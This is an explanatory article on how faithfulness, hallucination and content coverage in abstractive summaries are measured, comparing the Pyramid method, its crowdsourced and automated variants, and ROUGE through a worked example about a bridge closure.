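# Measuring faithfulness and hallucination in abstractive summarization with ROUGE, BERTScore, FEQA and the Pyramid method

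## What makes a summary faithful, and what can a measure compare it with?

Automatic summarization uses a computer to produce a shorter version of a text that keeps its main information. An extractive summarizer copies passages from the text, usually whole sentences. An abstractive summarizer, such as a large language model (LLM), writes new sentences, much as a person does when writing an abstract. See, Liu and Manning (2017), in *Get To The Point*, note that copying ensures a basic level of grammar and accuracy, but only an abstractive summarizer can paraphrase and generalize.

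A program that writes its own sentences can write a fluent one that the original text does not support, which researchers call hallucination. Four measures recur in the literature on scoring such summaries. ROUGE counts the words that a summary shares with a human-written one. BERTScore makes a similar comparison but matches words by their meaning in context. In the Pyramid method, human annotators mark which facts a summary conveys. FEQA generates questions from the summary and looks for the answers in the original text. Only FEQA is meant to detect hallucination, though people have used the others for it too.

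Up to three texts go into such a score. The source is the document to summarize. The reference is a summary that a person wrote, which serves as a model answer. The candidate is the summary under test. Take a short, invented news item as the source:

> The city council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Road bridge for repairs. Engineers found cracks in two of its supports in March. The work will cost £4 million and last until June.

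The reference is:

> The council will close the Mill Road bridge until June after engineers found cracks.

And there are three candidates:

- **Candidate A:** "Experts spotted damage, so a crossing on Mill Road is being shut till June."
- **Candidate B:** "The council will close the Mill Road bridge until March after engineers found cracks."
- **Candidate C:** "The work will cost £4 million."

Candidate A is a faithful paraphrase in almost entirely different words. Candidate B repeats the reference except for one word, which makes the date false. Candidate C is correct but leaves out the news.

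### Faithful and factual

A summary is faithful when the source states or implies everything in it. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) defines a hallucination as any span of a summary that the source does not support. It does not count paraphrase, or anything a reader can infer from the source, as hallucination. Even the reference summary for the bridge story relies on such an inference. The source gives June as the end of the work, and the reader has to infer that the bridge will stay shut until then.

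Maynez and colleagues sort hallucinations by where their material comes from. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the source. Candidate B contains one because it misuses March, which the source gives as the month when engineers found the cracks. An extrinsic hallucination adds material that the source lacks. Their example is a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith winning the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One summarizer described the rival candidate Sadiq Khan as a "former London mayor". This is intrinsic because the article mentions both Khan and the office but does not connect them in that way. Another summarizer placed the election in 2016. The date was correct, but it was an extrinsic hallucination because the article gave no year.

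Authors draw the line between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination slightly differently. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines intrinsic hallucinations as those that contradict the source, and extrinsic ones as those that the source can neither confirm nor refute. "Former London mayor" is awkward under that definition, because an article can fail to support the phrase without contradicting it. It is simpler to let "intrinsic" cover both misuse and contradiction.

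A summary is factual if its claims are true in the world, whether or not the source contains them. A summary can be faithful without being factual, and the reverse is also possible. If the newspaper reported the wrong cost for the bridge repairs, Candidate C would be faithful but false. If a candidate correctly added that the bridge crosses a railway, the addition would be factual but unfaithful.

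Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, wrote the two tests out formally. Their subject was question answering, with a short reference answer as the supporting text, but the tests carry over. Let S be the source and c any single claim in the candidate:

- The candidate is unfaithful if there is some c that S does not entail.
- The candidate is not factual if there is some c that S contradicts, or some c that is specific enough to check and is false.

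Entailment is the relation in which one text, if true, makes another true. The source has to entail the summary, though a good summary will not entail its much longer source. A source can also neither entail nor contradict a claim, as with the bridge source and the claim about the railway. Both tests pass a summary that is correct and adds nothing to the source, and both reject one with a false detail. Their results differ when a summary adds true information that the source doesn't contain.

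Maynez and colleagues found no consensus among researchers on whether a summary may add correct information that is not in the source. They favored allowing it, because people naturally draw on what they know when they summarize. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual!*, argued for the same position using a BBC article on the migrant crisis that mentions a "Mr Juncker". BART, a language model trained to summarize such articles, expanded this to "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". Neither the title nor the first name is in the article, but both are correct and help a reader who does not follow European politics.

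Ji and colleagues report, however, that most of the literature treats extrinsic hallucination with caution because it can't be verified against the source. Cao and colleagues' annotators often had to search the web to judge an unsupported name, date or number, and they marked it as non-factual if they could neither prove nor disprove it. Estimates of how often additions are true vary widely. Cao and colleagues found that about half of the added names and figures in BART's summaries were factual, while Maynez and colleagues, who judged whole summaries from older systems, found that less than a tenth of extrinsic hallucinations were true.

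The strict definition is more practical for measurement. A program given only the source and the candidate summary can't check claims against the rest of the world, so it can only flag those the source doesn't support. Someone who accepts background knowledge in a summary can still look up the flagged additions and keep the true ones.

Some authors write "factual" where others write "faithful". In *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) test facts against the article, which they treat as the "world", so their "factuality" is faithfulness in the sense used here.

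### Seven kinds of error

FRANK is a collection of 2,250 machine-written news summaries with human labels. Annotators went through them sentence by sentence, decided whether the article supported each one and, if it did not, chose from seven types of error. Applied to the bridge story, the types look like this:

| Error type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate | The action or relation | "The council voted to demolish the bridge." |
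| Entity | Who or what takes part | "The council found cracks in two supports." |
| Circumstance | The time, place or manner | "The work will last until March." |
| Coreference | What a pronoun or similar expression refers to | "Engineers found cracks. They voted to close the bridge." |
| Discourse link | The order or cause that connects two statements | "Engineers found cracks because the council closed the bridge." |
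| Out of article | The information is absent from the source | "The bridge opened in 1931." |
| Grammatical | The sentence is too garbled to mean anything | "The bridge cracks until have voted." |

Candidate B has a circumstance error. Out-of-article errors correspond to extrinsic hallucinations, and Pagnoni and colleagues count them as errors even when the added information is true. The list of factual errors also includes grammatical errors, because nobody can check a sentence against the source without knowing what it means, but minor slips do not count.

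The typology is useful because a measure can detect one kind of error well and miss another. A method that only looks for names absent from the source might catch an invented person but miss a pronoun that refers to the wrong person. In the coreference example above, every word could be either a common pronoun or a word from the source.

### Faithfulness and coverage

Candidate C contains no errors, but it is a poor summary because it lacks content coverage, the extent to which a candidate conveys the important information. Human evaluation schemes usually rate faithfulness and content coverage separately. In *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), experts scored summaries from 1 to 5 for "consistency", meaning that the source entails every statement, and for "relevance", meaning that the summary includes the important content and leaves out the rest. BanditSum, an extractive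 system, scored 4.99 for consistency and 3.81 for relevance, while one version of Pegasus, an abstractive system, scored 4.85 for consistency and 4.27 for relevance.

In much newer systems, summaries that capture more of the key facts are still not always more faithful. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, had 28 LLMs summarize 1,800 conversations. Models that write out intermediate reasoning before they answer captured more of the key facts than comparable models that do not, but they were no more faithful, and some were less so. For Qwen3-235B, the share of supported facts was 95.3% in the version without reasoning and 93.9% in the version with it.

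Definitions sometimes mix faithfulness with coverage. *Trust but Verify* (Lamsiyah, Nourbakhsh and Schommer, 2025) describes a faithful summary as one that neither adds, omits nor contradicts information. Taken literally, this would make every summary unfaithful, because every summary omits information. Omission belongs under coverage, except perhaps when it changes the meaning of what remains.

Zhou and colleagues compute faithfulness as a precision and coverage (their "completeness") as a recall. Precision is the share of what a candidate contains that is correct. Recall is the share of what it ought to contain that it does contain. Many measures combine the two into a single figure called F1:

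F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is closer to the lower of precision and recall than their ordinary average is. If the reference contains three facts (the bridge will close, it will stay closed until June, and engineers found cracks), a candidate that reads only "The bridge will close" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3. The ordinary average is 0.67, but F1 is 0.5.

What counts as "correct" depends on which text is the standard. A reference-based measure compares the candidate with one or more references, and a source-based measure compares it with the source. Candidate C's one fact, the £4 million, is in the source but not in the reference. The candidate's precision is therefore 1 against the source and 0 against the reference, where a made-up fact would also score 0.

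A reference records what one person thought worth keeping, which a measure of coverage needs to know and the source does not show. But a reference leaves out most of what the source contains, and a second writer might well have included the cost. Fabbri and colleagues used eleven references for each article in some of their tests, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. References can also include details that the source does not support. The human-written summary of the article about Zac Goldsmith gives the year 2016 too, so a reference-based measure would reward a candidate summary for including it.

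Comparing a summary with its source fits the definition of faithfulness much better, but it doesn't show whether the summary covers what is important. Maynez and colleagues point out that a source always entails its own first sentence, so a summarizer could get a perfect score by copying that sentence.

Counting facts by hand gives these results for the three candidates:

| Candidate | Facts that the source supports | Reference facts conveyed |
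|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| B | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| C | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 |

A good faithfulness measure should rank A and C equal first, with B below them. A good coverage measure should rank A first, then B, then C, because B includes the closure and the cracks even though its date is wrong. A strict marker might take something off A for writing "damage" where the source has "cracks", but hardly enough to change either order. Even a perfect coverage measure will therefore rank B above C, which is the wrong order if someone reads its scores as measures of faithfulness.

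### The two news datasets

A reader can easily judge three sentences about a bridge by eye. To learn how a measure behaves in general, researchers run it on hundreds of machine-written summaries. For years, most of these were summaries of articles from two news collections.

CNN/DailyMail contains about 312,000 articles from the two outlets. Its references are the bullet points that accompanied each article, joined into a text of three or four sentences. Researchers first built the dataset for question answering and later adapted it for summarization. *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018) introduced XSum, short for "extreme summarization". XSum has 226,711 BBC articles, each with a one-sentence reference, and the references average 23 words.

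The collections differ in abstractiveness, which is how far a summary's wording departs from that of its source. Narayan and colleagues counted the words and two-word sequences in the reference summaries that do not occur in the articles. About 17% of the words and 54% of the two-word sequences were new in both CNN and DailyMail, compared with 36% and 83% in XSum.

More than half of the two-word sequences in CNN/DailyMail's reference summaries do not appear in the articles, so the dataset's reputation as near-extractive better describes which methods succeed on it. See and colleagues found that copying the first three sentences of each article scored 40.3 on the single-word version of ROUGE, while their best abstractive system scored 39.5. Copying the opening works poorly on XSum, where the first sentence of the article scores only 16.3.

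XSum's reference summaries are the introductory sentences that journalists wrote for their articles, and the dataset uses only the rest of each article as the source. If a journalist gave a full name or a date only in the introduction, the source lacks that detail. Many XSum references therefore contain extrinsic hallucinations, most of them presumably true. The single-sentence format also affects which errors can occur. Pagnoni and colleagues found no coreference or discourse link errors in the XSum summaries, because there is no second sentence to link to.

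### Agreement with people

Researchers usually test a measure by checking whether its scores rise and fall with human ratings of the same summaries. A correlation coefficient expresses this as a number from −1 to 1, with 0 for no relation. Pearson correlation measures how close the relation between the two sets of scores is to a straight line. Spearman correlation uses only the rankings. If people rate three summaries 1, 2 and 3 and a measure gives them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the rankings match and the Spearman correlation is 1, but the Pearson correlation is only 0.92 because the measure's scores rise unevenly. Some studies prefer Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, which compares the number of pairs of summaries that the two sets of scores put in the same order with the number they put in opposite orders.

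A second choice has a larger effect on the result. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, define two levels of correlation for a test in which several summarizers each summarize the same set of documents:

- System-level correlation: average each summarizer's scores over all the documents, do the same with the human ratings, and correlate the averages.
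- Summary-level correlation: for each document, correlate the scores of the different summaries with the human ratings, then average these correlations over the documents.

Suppose three summarizers each summarize two articles, and people rate their summaries 1, 2 and 3 on both. A measure scores them 1, 5 and 3 on the first article and 3, 1 and 5 on the second. Averaging cancels out the errors on individual summaries and gives the summarizers scores of 2, 3 and 4, so the system-level correlation is 1. The correlation within each article is only 0.5, so the summary-level correlation is also 0.5. This measure could pick the best of the three summarizers but would be a poor guide to the quality of an individual summary. A variant of the summary-level correlation pools all the summaries without grouping them by document, so two papers can report "summary-level" correlations that are not comparable.

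Pooling summaries from more than one dataset can also make a measure seem to agree with people more than it does. XSum summaries contain more errors than CNN/DailyMail summaries, and they are also shorter and more abstractive. A measure that only gave low scores to short, abstractive summaries would therefore appear to agree with people, even if it could not tell a good summary from a bad one within either dataset. Pagnoni and colleagues saw signs of this in their own data, where the apparent agreement was much stronger over the whole collection than within its parts. They therefore report partial correlations, which control for the dataset and the summarizer when comparing the measure's scores with the human ones.

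## How does the Pyramid method score content, and what happens to a false statement?

Two people who summarize the same articles will pick partly different facts, and both summaries can be good. Nenkova and Passonneau (2004), in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization*, designed the Pyramid method to account for this variation. They collect several reference summaries and give the most weight to the facts that most of the writers included.

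In the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), the largest evaluation of summarizers at the time, research groups ran their programs on the same sets of news articles each year. In 2003 four people each wrote a 100-word summary of every set, and one of the four summaries served as the reference. Software split the reference into clauses. For each clause, a judge marked the sentences in the candidate summary that conveyed any part of it, then estimated how much of its meaning they covered, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20. The candidate's score was the average over the clauses.

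People found these percentages hard to estimate. Nenkova and Passonneau cite an earlier experiment in which judges agreed with their own previous judgement only 82% of the time. Human-written summaries sometimes scored as low as 0.1, while some machine-written ones reached 0.5. Using a single reference was part of the problem. *The Pyramid Method* (Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, 2007) reports an analysis of the first conference in which the choice of reference affected a score more than the choice of summarizer did.

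### Marking the content units

The Pyramid method compares summaries by their summary content units (SCUs). An SCU is a fact, no longer than a clause, that annotators find in one or more reference summaries. They look for similar sentences in different references, then pick out the words in each that express the same fact.

In Nenkova and Passonneau's example, four summaries mention two Libyan suspects in the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am jet over Lockerbie, Scotland. Three writers say the suspects were "indicted", and the fourth says the United States and Britain "accused" them. The annotators treated all four statements as one SCU, labeled "two Libyans were officially accused of the Lockerbie bombing". Three of the summaries also give the year of the indictment, 1991, which is a separate SCU.

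An SCU's weight is the number of references that contain it, so the accusation has a weight of 4 and the year a weight of 3. SCUs of equal weight form a tier. Few facts appear in every reference and many appear in only one, so the tiers widen toward the bottom, like a pyramid. For *Applying the Pyramid Method in DUC 2005*, Passonneau, Nenkova and colleagues (2005) built 20 pyramids from seven references each. The average pyramid had 120 SCUs, of which 73 appeared in only one reference and two appeared in all seven.

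To score a candidate, an annotator marks each SCU in the pyramid that the candidate expresses, in whatever words. A candidate that said the two Libyans were indicted in 1992 would earn 4 for the accusation and nothing for the year, the same score it would get if it gave no year.

### The original score

Let D be the total weight of the SCUs that a candidate expresses. With n references, and with Dᵢ standing for the number of those SCUs that have weight i:

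D = 1 × D₁ + 2 × D₂ + … + n × Dₙ

The candidate may also state facts that are not in the pyramid. The annotator splits these into SCUs too, and they have a weight of zero. If the candidate has X SCUs in all, including those of weight zero, then Max is the total weight of the X heaviest SCUs in the pyramid. The score is:

P = D / Max

Summaries with different content can therefore both score 1. If a pyramid has two SCUs of weight 4 and four of weight 3, an ideal summary of four SCUs contains both SCUs of weight 4 and any two of weight 3, so there are six possible combinations.

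The bridge story from the previous section needs three more references:

- "The council will close the Mill Road bridge until June after engineers found cracks." (the original reference)
- "Cracked supports will keep the Mill Road bridge shut until June."
- "The Mill Road bridge will shut until June, at a cost of £4 million."
- "The cracked Mill Road bridge will close, at a cost of £4 million."

All four references mention the closure, so it has a weight of 4. The damage and the June date each appear in three references and have a weight of 3, and the cost has a weight of 2.

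Candidate A ("Experts spotted damage, so a crossing on Mill Road is being shut till June") expresses the three heaviest SCUs and scores 10/10. Its different wording doesn't matter because a person matches the meanings. Candidate B has the closure and the damage, plus a false date of March that matches nothing in the pyramid. Its D is 7 and its X is 3, so it scores 7/10. Candidate C mentions only the cost and scores 2/4, because a single SCU could have earned 4.

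### The modified score

The original score depends on X, which is difficult to count because annotators have to decide how many facts there are in text that matches nothing in the pyramid. In 2005, DUC's participants and other volunteers did the matching, and Passonneau and colleagues found that this count was the largest source of inconsistency between them.

They therefore introduced a modified score, which replaces X with the average number of SCUs in a reference. Annotators can then ignore anything that is not in the pyramid. The weights in the bridge pyramid add up to 12 across four references, so the average reference has three SCUs, and Max is 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 for every candidate. A and B keep their scores, but C drops from 2/4 to 2/10. Nenkova and colleagues compare the original score to precision and the modified one to recall.

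The 2005 paper's formula for the average number of SCUs per reference does not match its description in words. The formula divides the number of distinct SCUs by the number of references, and the paper gives the result as 17 (120 divided by seven). But an SCU of weight 4 occurs in four references, so it should count four times. The weights in the average 2005 pyramid add up to 224, which makes 32 SCUs per reference. For the bridge pyramid, the printed formula would give an average of one SCU, a Max of 4 and a seemingly impossible score of 10/4 for Candidate A. The 2007 article's verbal definition of the size, the average number of SCUs in the references, gives the expected 10/10.

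The two scores had a correlation of 0.96 across the 25 automatic systems in DUC 2005. The organizers of the 2006 evaluation used only the modified score, as Passonneau, McKeown and colleagues (2006) explain in *Applying the Pyramid Method in the 2006 Document Understanding Conference*.

### What a false statement costs

A few small changes to the candidates show how each score treats a false statement:

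| Summary | D | Original score | Modified score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10/10 = 1.00 | 10/10 = 1.00 |
| A, plus "The mayor has resigned." | 10 | 10/12 = 0.83 | 10/10 = 1.00 |
| B, with its false date | 7 | 7/10 = 0.70 | 7/10 = 0.70 |
| B, with the Tuesday vote instead of the date | 7 | 7/10 = 0.70 | 7/10 = 0.70 |
| B, with no date | 7 | 7/7 = 1.00 | 7/10 = 0.70 |
| C | 2 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 2/10 = 0.20 |

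The source says that the council voted on Tuesday, but none of the four references mentions it. A summary that includes this true fact gets the same score as one with a false date. In the original score, the true fact and the false date both have a weight of zero and increase X. Neither affects the modified score, so B loses marks only for leaving out June. An invented resignation lowers A's original score to 0.83, but a true fact missing from the pyramid would lower it by the same amount.

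The modified score therefore made the method more consistent by removing the only part of it that responded to additions. This was a reasonable tradeoff in 2005 because the systems in that evaluation were mostly extractive, and a program that copies whole sentences seldom introduces false statements. But an abstractive summary can cover every important fact, add several false statements and still get full marks.

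Neither score would be easy to fix, because the annotator works from the pyramid and the candidate summary and does not need to read the source. The reference summaries take the place of the source, even where they contain errors.

### Annotators and the number of references

The method measures coverage fairly consistently. To test this, Nenkova and Passonneau each marked the SCUs in the same four summaries of news about Philippine Airlines. Their agreement was 0.81 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Scores based on the two sets of SCUs did not differ significantly.

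Matching candidates to a finished pyramid was harder for the DUC 2005 volunteers. On the six sets of articles that two people annotated, alpha ranged from 0.49 to 0.68. The annotators' modified scores agreed more closely than their individual decisions, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.95 and an average difference of just under 0.06. Nenkova and Passonneau had earlier suggested that summaries less than 0.06 apart are about equally informative. A difference of nearly 0.06 is still a lot of noise for one set of articles, since the best and worst systems in DUC 2005 were only 0.14 apart on average over all 20 sets.

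The number of references matters more. Nenkova and Passonneau collected ten human summaries for each of three sets of articles. They scored pairs of summaries against pyramids of every size from one to eight references, then compared the results with those from nine references, which they took as correct:

| References in the pyramid | Pairs misjudged in any way | Different pairs put in the wrong order |
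|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 8% |
| 3 | 18% | 1% |
| 4 | 14% | 0% |
| 5 | 10% | 0% |

They concluded that a pyramid needs at least five references, though elsewhere in the paper they say four or five best balance effort and reliability.

A pyramid built from too few references can rank summaries wrongly. One human summary about Philippine Airlines scored 0.76 against a pyramid of three references because it contained three of the four facts that all three writers had included. It scored only 0.52 against nine references because it left out the airline's failed negotiations with Cathay Pacific and the agreement that President Estrada brokered to end the shutdown. Most of the nine writers included these facts, but they had low weights in the smaller pyramid. Another person's summary of the same articles rose from 0.43 to 0.63, overtaking the first.

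Teufel and van Halteren estimate that 20 to 30 references are needed. Nenkova and colleagues attribute this higher number to a stricter test, which counts every change in the ranking, even between summaries with almost identical scores.

### Cheaper versions

Five references and trained annotators are expensive. Shapira, Gabay and colleagues (2019), in *Crowdsourcing Lightweight Pyramids for Manual Summary Evaluation*, designed a version known as LitePyramid for untrained workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Two workers each write eight short factual statements from each reference. Rather than merging equivalent statements and weighting them, the researchers draw a random sample of 32 statements per topic. A fact that several references mention is more likely to appear in the sample, perhaps more than once. Five workers then decide whether the candidate implies each statement, and the score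 is the share of statements that a majority judges to be implied.

LitePyramid cost $108 per summarizer for 20 topics. Its system-level correlation with the original expert Pyramid scores was 0.81 on the DUC 2005 data and 0.74 on the 2006 data. When experts instead rated each summary as a whole, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.60. LitePyramid may be slightly more lenient about false details, since workers are told to ignore minor differences in content between the statement and the summary.

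In *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*, Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020) applied the approach to CNN/DailyMail, which has only one reference per article, and extracted about 10.5 SCUs from each reference. Every SCU therefore has a weight of 1, so the score is the share of one writer's facts that the candidate conveys. This brings back the dependence on one person's choices that Nenkova and Passonneau wanted to avoid.

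Later versions kept the single reference and refined the units. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) divided references into "atomic content units", facts small enough that splitting them further would not make the annotator's decision clearer. They wrote all the units themselves and hired crowd workers to match them to summaries. Agreement between annotators (alpha) was about 0.75, compared with 0.66 in Bhandari and colleagues' data. The resulting collection, RoSE, contains about 22,000 scored summaries from 28 summarizers on three datasets.

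Because a longer summary has more chances to match a unit, Liu and colleagues also offer a version of the score with a length penalty. For a candidate L times as long as its reference, where L is greater than 1, they multiply the score by:

e^((1 − L) / α)

The constant α (unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha) sets the strength of the penalty and is chosen so that scores no longer rise with length. The penalty discourages padding, but it lowers the score equally for a true sentence and a false one of the same length.

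In *QAPyramid*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024) object that even atomic units are scored all or nothing. If a reference says that a British firm developed a vaccine and the candidate says only that the vaccine took 30 years to develop, the candidate gets no credit for saying that someone developed it. They replace each unit with question-and-answer pairs, one for each role that a verb involves, such as who did it, to what and when. An average CNN/DailyMail reference yields 17 pairs, compared with 11 atomic content units. In 21% of cases, a candidate conveyed some but not all of a verb's pairs. Annotators agreed about as much as in RoSE, with an alpha of 0.74.

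Smaller units also reduce the penalty for a false detail. The original bridge reference could become five pairs: who will close something (the council), what they will close (the bridge), until when (June), who found something (engineers) and what they found (cracks). Candidate B gets four because only its date is wrong. Candidate A also gets four because it does not say who is closing the bridge. A harmless omission now lowers the score as much as a false date, so the two candidates tie.

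### Automated versions

A program can do the matching, write the units, or do both. In *Finding a Balanced Degree of Automation for Summary Evaluation*, Zhang and Bansal (2021) used an entailment model, trained to judge whether one text entails another, for the matching. They called this method Lite²Pyramid. Their fully automatic version, Lite³Pyramid, also generates the units, using software that identifies who did what to whom in each sentence.

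Entailment models usually classify a statement as entailed by the text, contradicted by it, or neither. In principle, this would separate Candidate B, which contradicts the June date, from a candidate that leaves the date out. But Zhang and Bansal got the best results from a model they had retrained to use only two labels, "present" and "not present". They were trying to reproduce human Pyramid scores, which also don't distinguish contradictions from omissions.

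*Towards Interpretable and Efficient Automatic Reference-Based Summarization Evaluation* (2023) describes a similar pair of models, one to write atomic content units and one to match them, both trained on RoSE. Zhang and colleagues automated QAPyramid with a specialized model to write the questions and GPT-4o to do the matching. They tested it on 50 articles and ten summarizers, using summary-level Kendall's tau to measure correlation with human QAPyramid scores. The correlation was 0.63 when people wrote the questions and GPT-4o did the matching, and 0.55 when both steps were automated, compared with 0.56 for Lite³Pyramid and 0.50 for single-word ROUGE. The test favors measures that use QAPyramid's own units, so the advantage over ROUGE may be smaller than it looks. However, GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and newer ones would probably match more accurately.

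Nawrath, Nowak and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation*, asked whether anyone needs to write SCUs. They kept the matching model the same and varied the units it looked for, which included human SCUs, statements that GPT-4 wrote from the reference, the reference's own sentences, and random phrases of three to five words. The table gives Pearson correlations with human Pyramid scores, first at the system level and then at the summary level. The first two datasets, from CNN/DailyMail and XSum, have one reference for each article. The third, from DUC's successor TAC, has four.

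| Units | REALSumm (CNN/DailyMail) | PyrXSum (XSum) | TAC 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human SCUs | 0.95 / 0.59 | 0.98 / 0.70 | 0.99 / 0.76 |
| GPT-4 statements | 0.92 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.58 | 0.98 / 0.71 |
| Whole sentences | 0.93 / 0.48 | 0.97 / 0.37 | 0.97 / 0.73 |
| Random phrases | 0.90 / 0.36 | 0.94 / 0.38 | 0.96 / 0.65 |

For ranking summarizers, whole sentences work almost as well as SCUs, and random phrases do only slightly worse. The choice of unit matters much more for judging individual summaries, especially on XSum. An XSum reference has about two sentences, so splitting it into sentences gives only about two units to match, and each may contain several facts. The four TAC references have 27 sentences in total, so their sentences already form a fairly detailed list. The comparison is slightly unfair to the alternatives because Zhang and Bansal trained the matching model on human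 SCUs.

Researchers still use content units. *PreSumm* (2025) trains a model to predict how well summarizers will do on a document before they summarize it, using RoSE's scores as the correct answers. *SCURank* (2026) uses SCUs to rank several summaries of the same text. Other researchers have used content units to test ROUGE and BERTScore. But all the correlations above measure how well metrics agree with people about coverage, so even a perfect automated pyramid would give Candidate B the same score whether it contained a false date or a true fact missing from the references.

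Zhang and colleagues point out that the procedure also works in reverse, by taking units from the candidate and searching for them in the source. The score is then the share of the candidate's facts that the source supports, which we counted by hand for the bridge candidates in the previous section.

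## What does ROUGE count, and why can a false summary score well?

ROUGE requires only a reference summary and a program that counts the words it shares with the candidate, whereas the Pyramid method requires people to write and match content units, or models trained on their work. Lin (2004) proposed ROUGE ("Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation") as a less laborious substitute for the human coverage scoring at DUC. Lin estimated that even a simple manual evaluation at DUC's scale would take more than 3,000 hours. The idea came from BLEU, which scores machine translations by the word sequences they share with human ones.

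### Counting matches

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words. ROUGE-N compares the n-grams in the candidate and the reference, so ROUGE-1 compares single words and ROUGE-2 compares pairs of adjacent words. A match is an n-gram that occurs in both texts. If one text repeats an n-gram more often than the other, the extra copies don't count as matches.

- ROUGE-N recall = matches / n-grams in the reference
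- ROUGE-N precision = matches / n-grams in the candidate

Lin's original formula measures recall, and DUC used recall alone. A longer candidate has more chances to match, so recall works best when every summary has the same length limit, as it did at DUC. Later papers often report F1 instead, and many multiply the scores by 100.

ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Recall is the LCS length divided by the number of words in the reference, and precision is the LCS length divided by the number of words in the candidate. For summaries of several sentences, ROUGE-L compares each reference sentence with every candidate sentence and counts every reference word that appears in at least one match.

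Lin compares the reference "police killed the gunman" with two candidates, "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". Both share three words and one word pair ("the gunman") with the reference, so they get the same ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 scores. ROUGE-L gives the first 0.75 because all three shared words are in the same order as in the reference, and the second 0.5 because only "the gunman" is.

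ROUGE-S counts pairs of words that occur in the same order in both texts, however far apart they are. It gives these two candidates 0.5 and 0.17. ROUGE-S4 limits the gap between the two words to reduce accidental matches, and ROUGE-SU4 also counts single words.

When there are several references, Lin scores the candidate against each one and keeps the highest score. In a step called jackknifing, the program leaves out each reference in turn, finds the highest score among the rest, and averages the results. This makes human and machine scores comparable, since a person's summary can only be compared with the summaries other people wrote. Some later software averages the scores over all the references instead.

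### Lin's validation

Lin tested 17 versions of ROUGE against human scores for the summaries from DUC 2001, 2002 and 2003. The human scores were clause-by-clause coverage percentages, which preceded the Pyramid method. The table gives system-level Pearson correlations for the versions that used several references and left the words unaltered.

| Task | Summaries judged per system | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
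|---|---|---|---|---|
| One article in 100 words, 2001 | 149 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| One article in 100 words, 2002 | 295 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| One article in 10 words, 2003 | 624 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Several articles in 100 words, 2001 | 29 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Several articles in 100 words, 2002 | 59 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Several articles in 100 words, 2003 | 30 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.53 |

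ROUGE scores agreed closely with the judges' scores on summaries of single articles, but much less well on summaries that combined several. Lin suggests that the judges scored too few multi-article summaries to give stable averages. This fits the better results in 2002, when they scored about twice as many.

The judges compared summaries with a reference, not with the source. A correlation of 0.99 therefore shows that ROUGE can rank summarizers by coverage, but is no evidence that it detects false statements.

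*Re-evaluating Automatic Summarization with BLEU and 192 Shades of ROUGE* (Graham, 2015) argues that coverage scores are a poor test even of general quality. A summary with its sentences in reverse order would get the same coverage score as the original. Coverage is also a kind of recall, so testing against it favors the recall versions of ROUGE. When Graham averaged the coverage scores from DUC 2004 with ratings of linguistic quality, the best version of ROUGE was one that measures precision.

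### Scoring the bridge summaries

The bridge reference has 14 words: "The council will close the Mill Road bridge until June after engineers found cracks." Candidate B differs only in having "March" instead of "June", so it matches 13 of the 14 words. Candidate A also has 14 words but shares only "Mill", "Road" and "June" with the reference. Candidate C has six words and shares "the" and "will", which gives it a precision of 2/6 and a recall of 2/14.

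For comparison, another false summary inserts "not" into the reference: "The council will not close the Mill Road bridge…" A further one swaps the council and the engineers: "Engineers will close the Mill Road bridge until June after the council found cracks." All scores below are F1.

| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a faithful paraphrase | 3/14 = 0.21 | 1/13 = 0.08 | 0.21 |
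| B, with a false date | 13/14 = 0.93 | 11/13 = 0.85 | 0.93 |
| C, true but off the main point | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Reference with "not" | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Reference with roles swapped | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

All three false summaries score far above the two true ones. ROUGE also gets coverage wrong, since Candidate A conveys every fact in the reference but scores almost the same as C, which conveys none.

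One wrong word lowers a ROUGE score only slightly because every word counts equally. In a 100-word summary with a reference of the same length, it lowers ROUGE-1 by 0.01 and ROUGE-2 by about 0.02 at most. The drop doesn't depend on how the word changes the meaning. Changing "close" to "shut" in the reference preserves the meaning, but it produces exactly the same scores as Candidate B's false date.

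Adding "not" lowers the score even less. The summary still contains every word of the reference, so ROUGE-1 recall stays at 1 and only precision drops slightly. Some researchers set ROUGE to ignore stopwords (common words such as "the" and "of"). If their list includes "not", the negated summary gets a perfect ROUGE-1 score.

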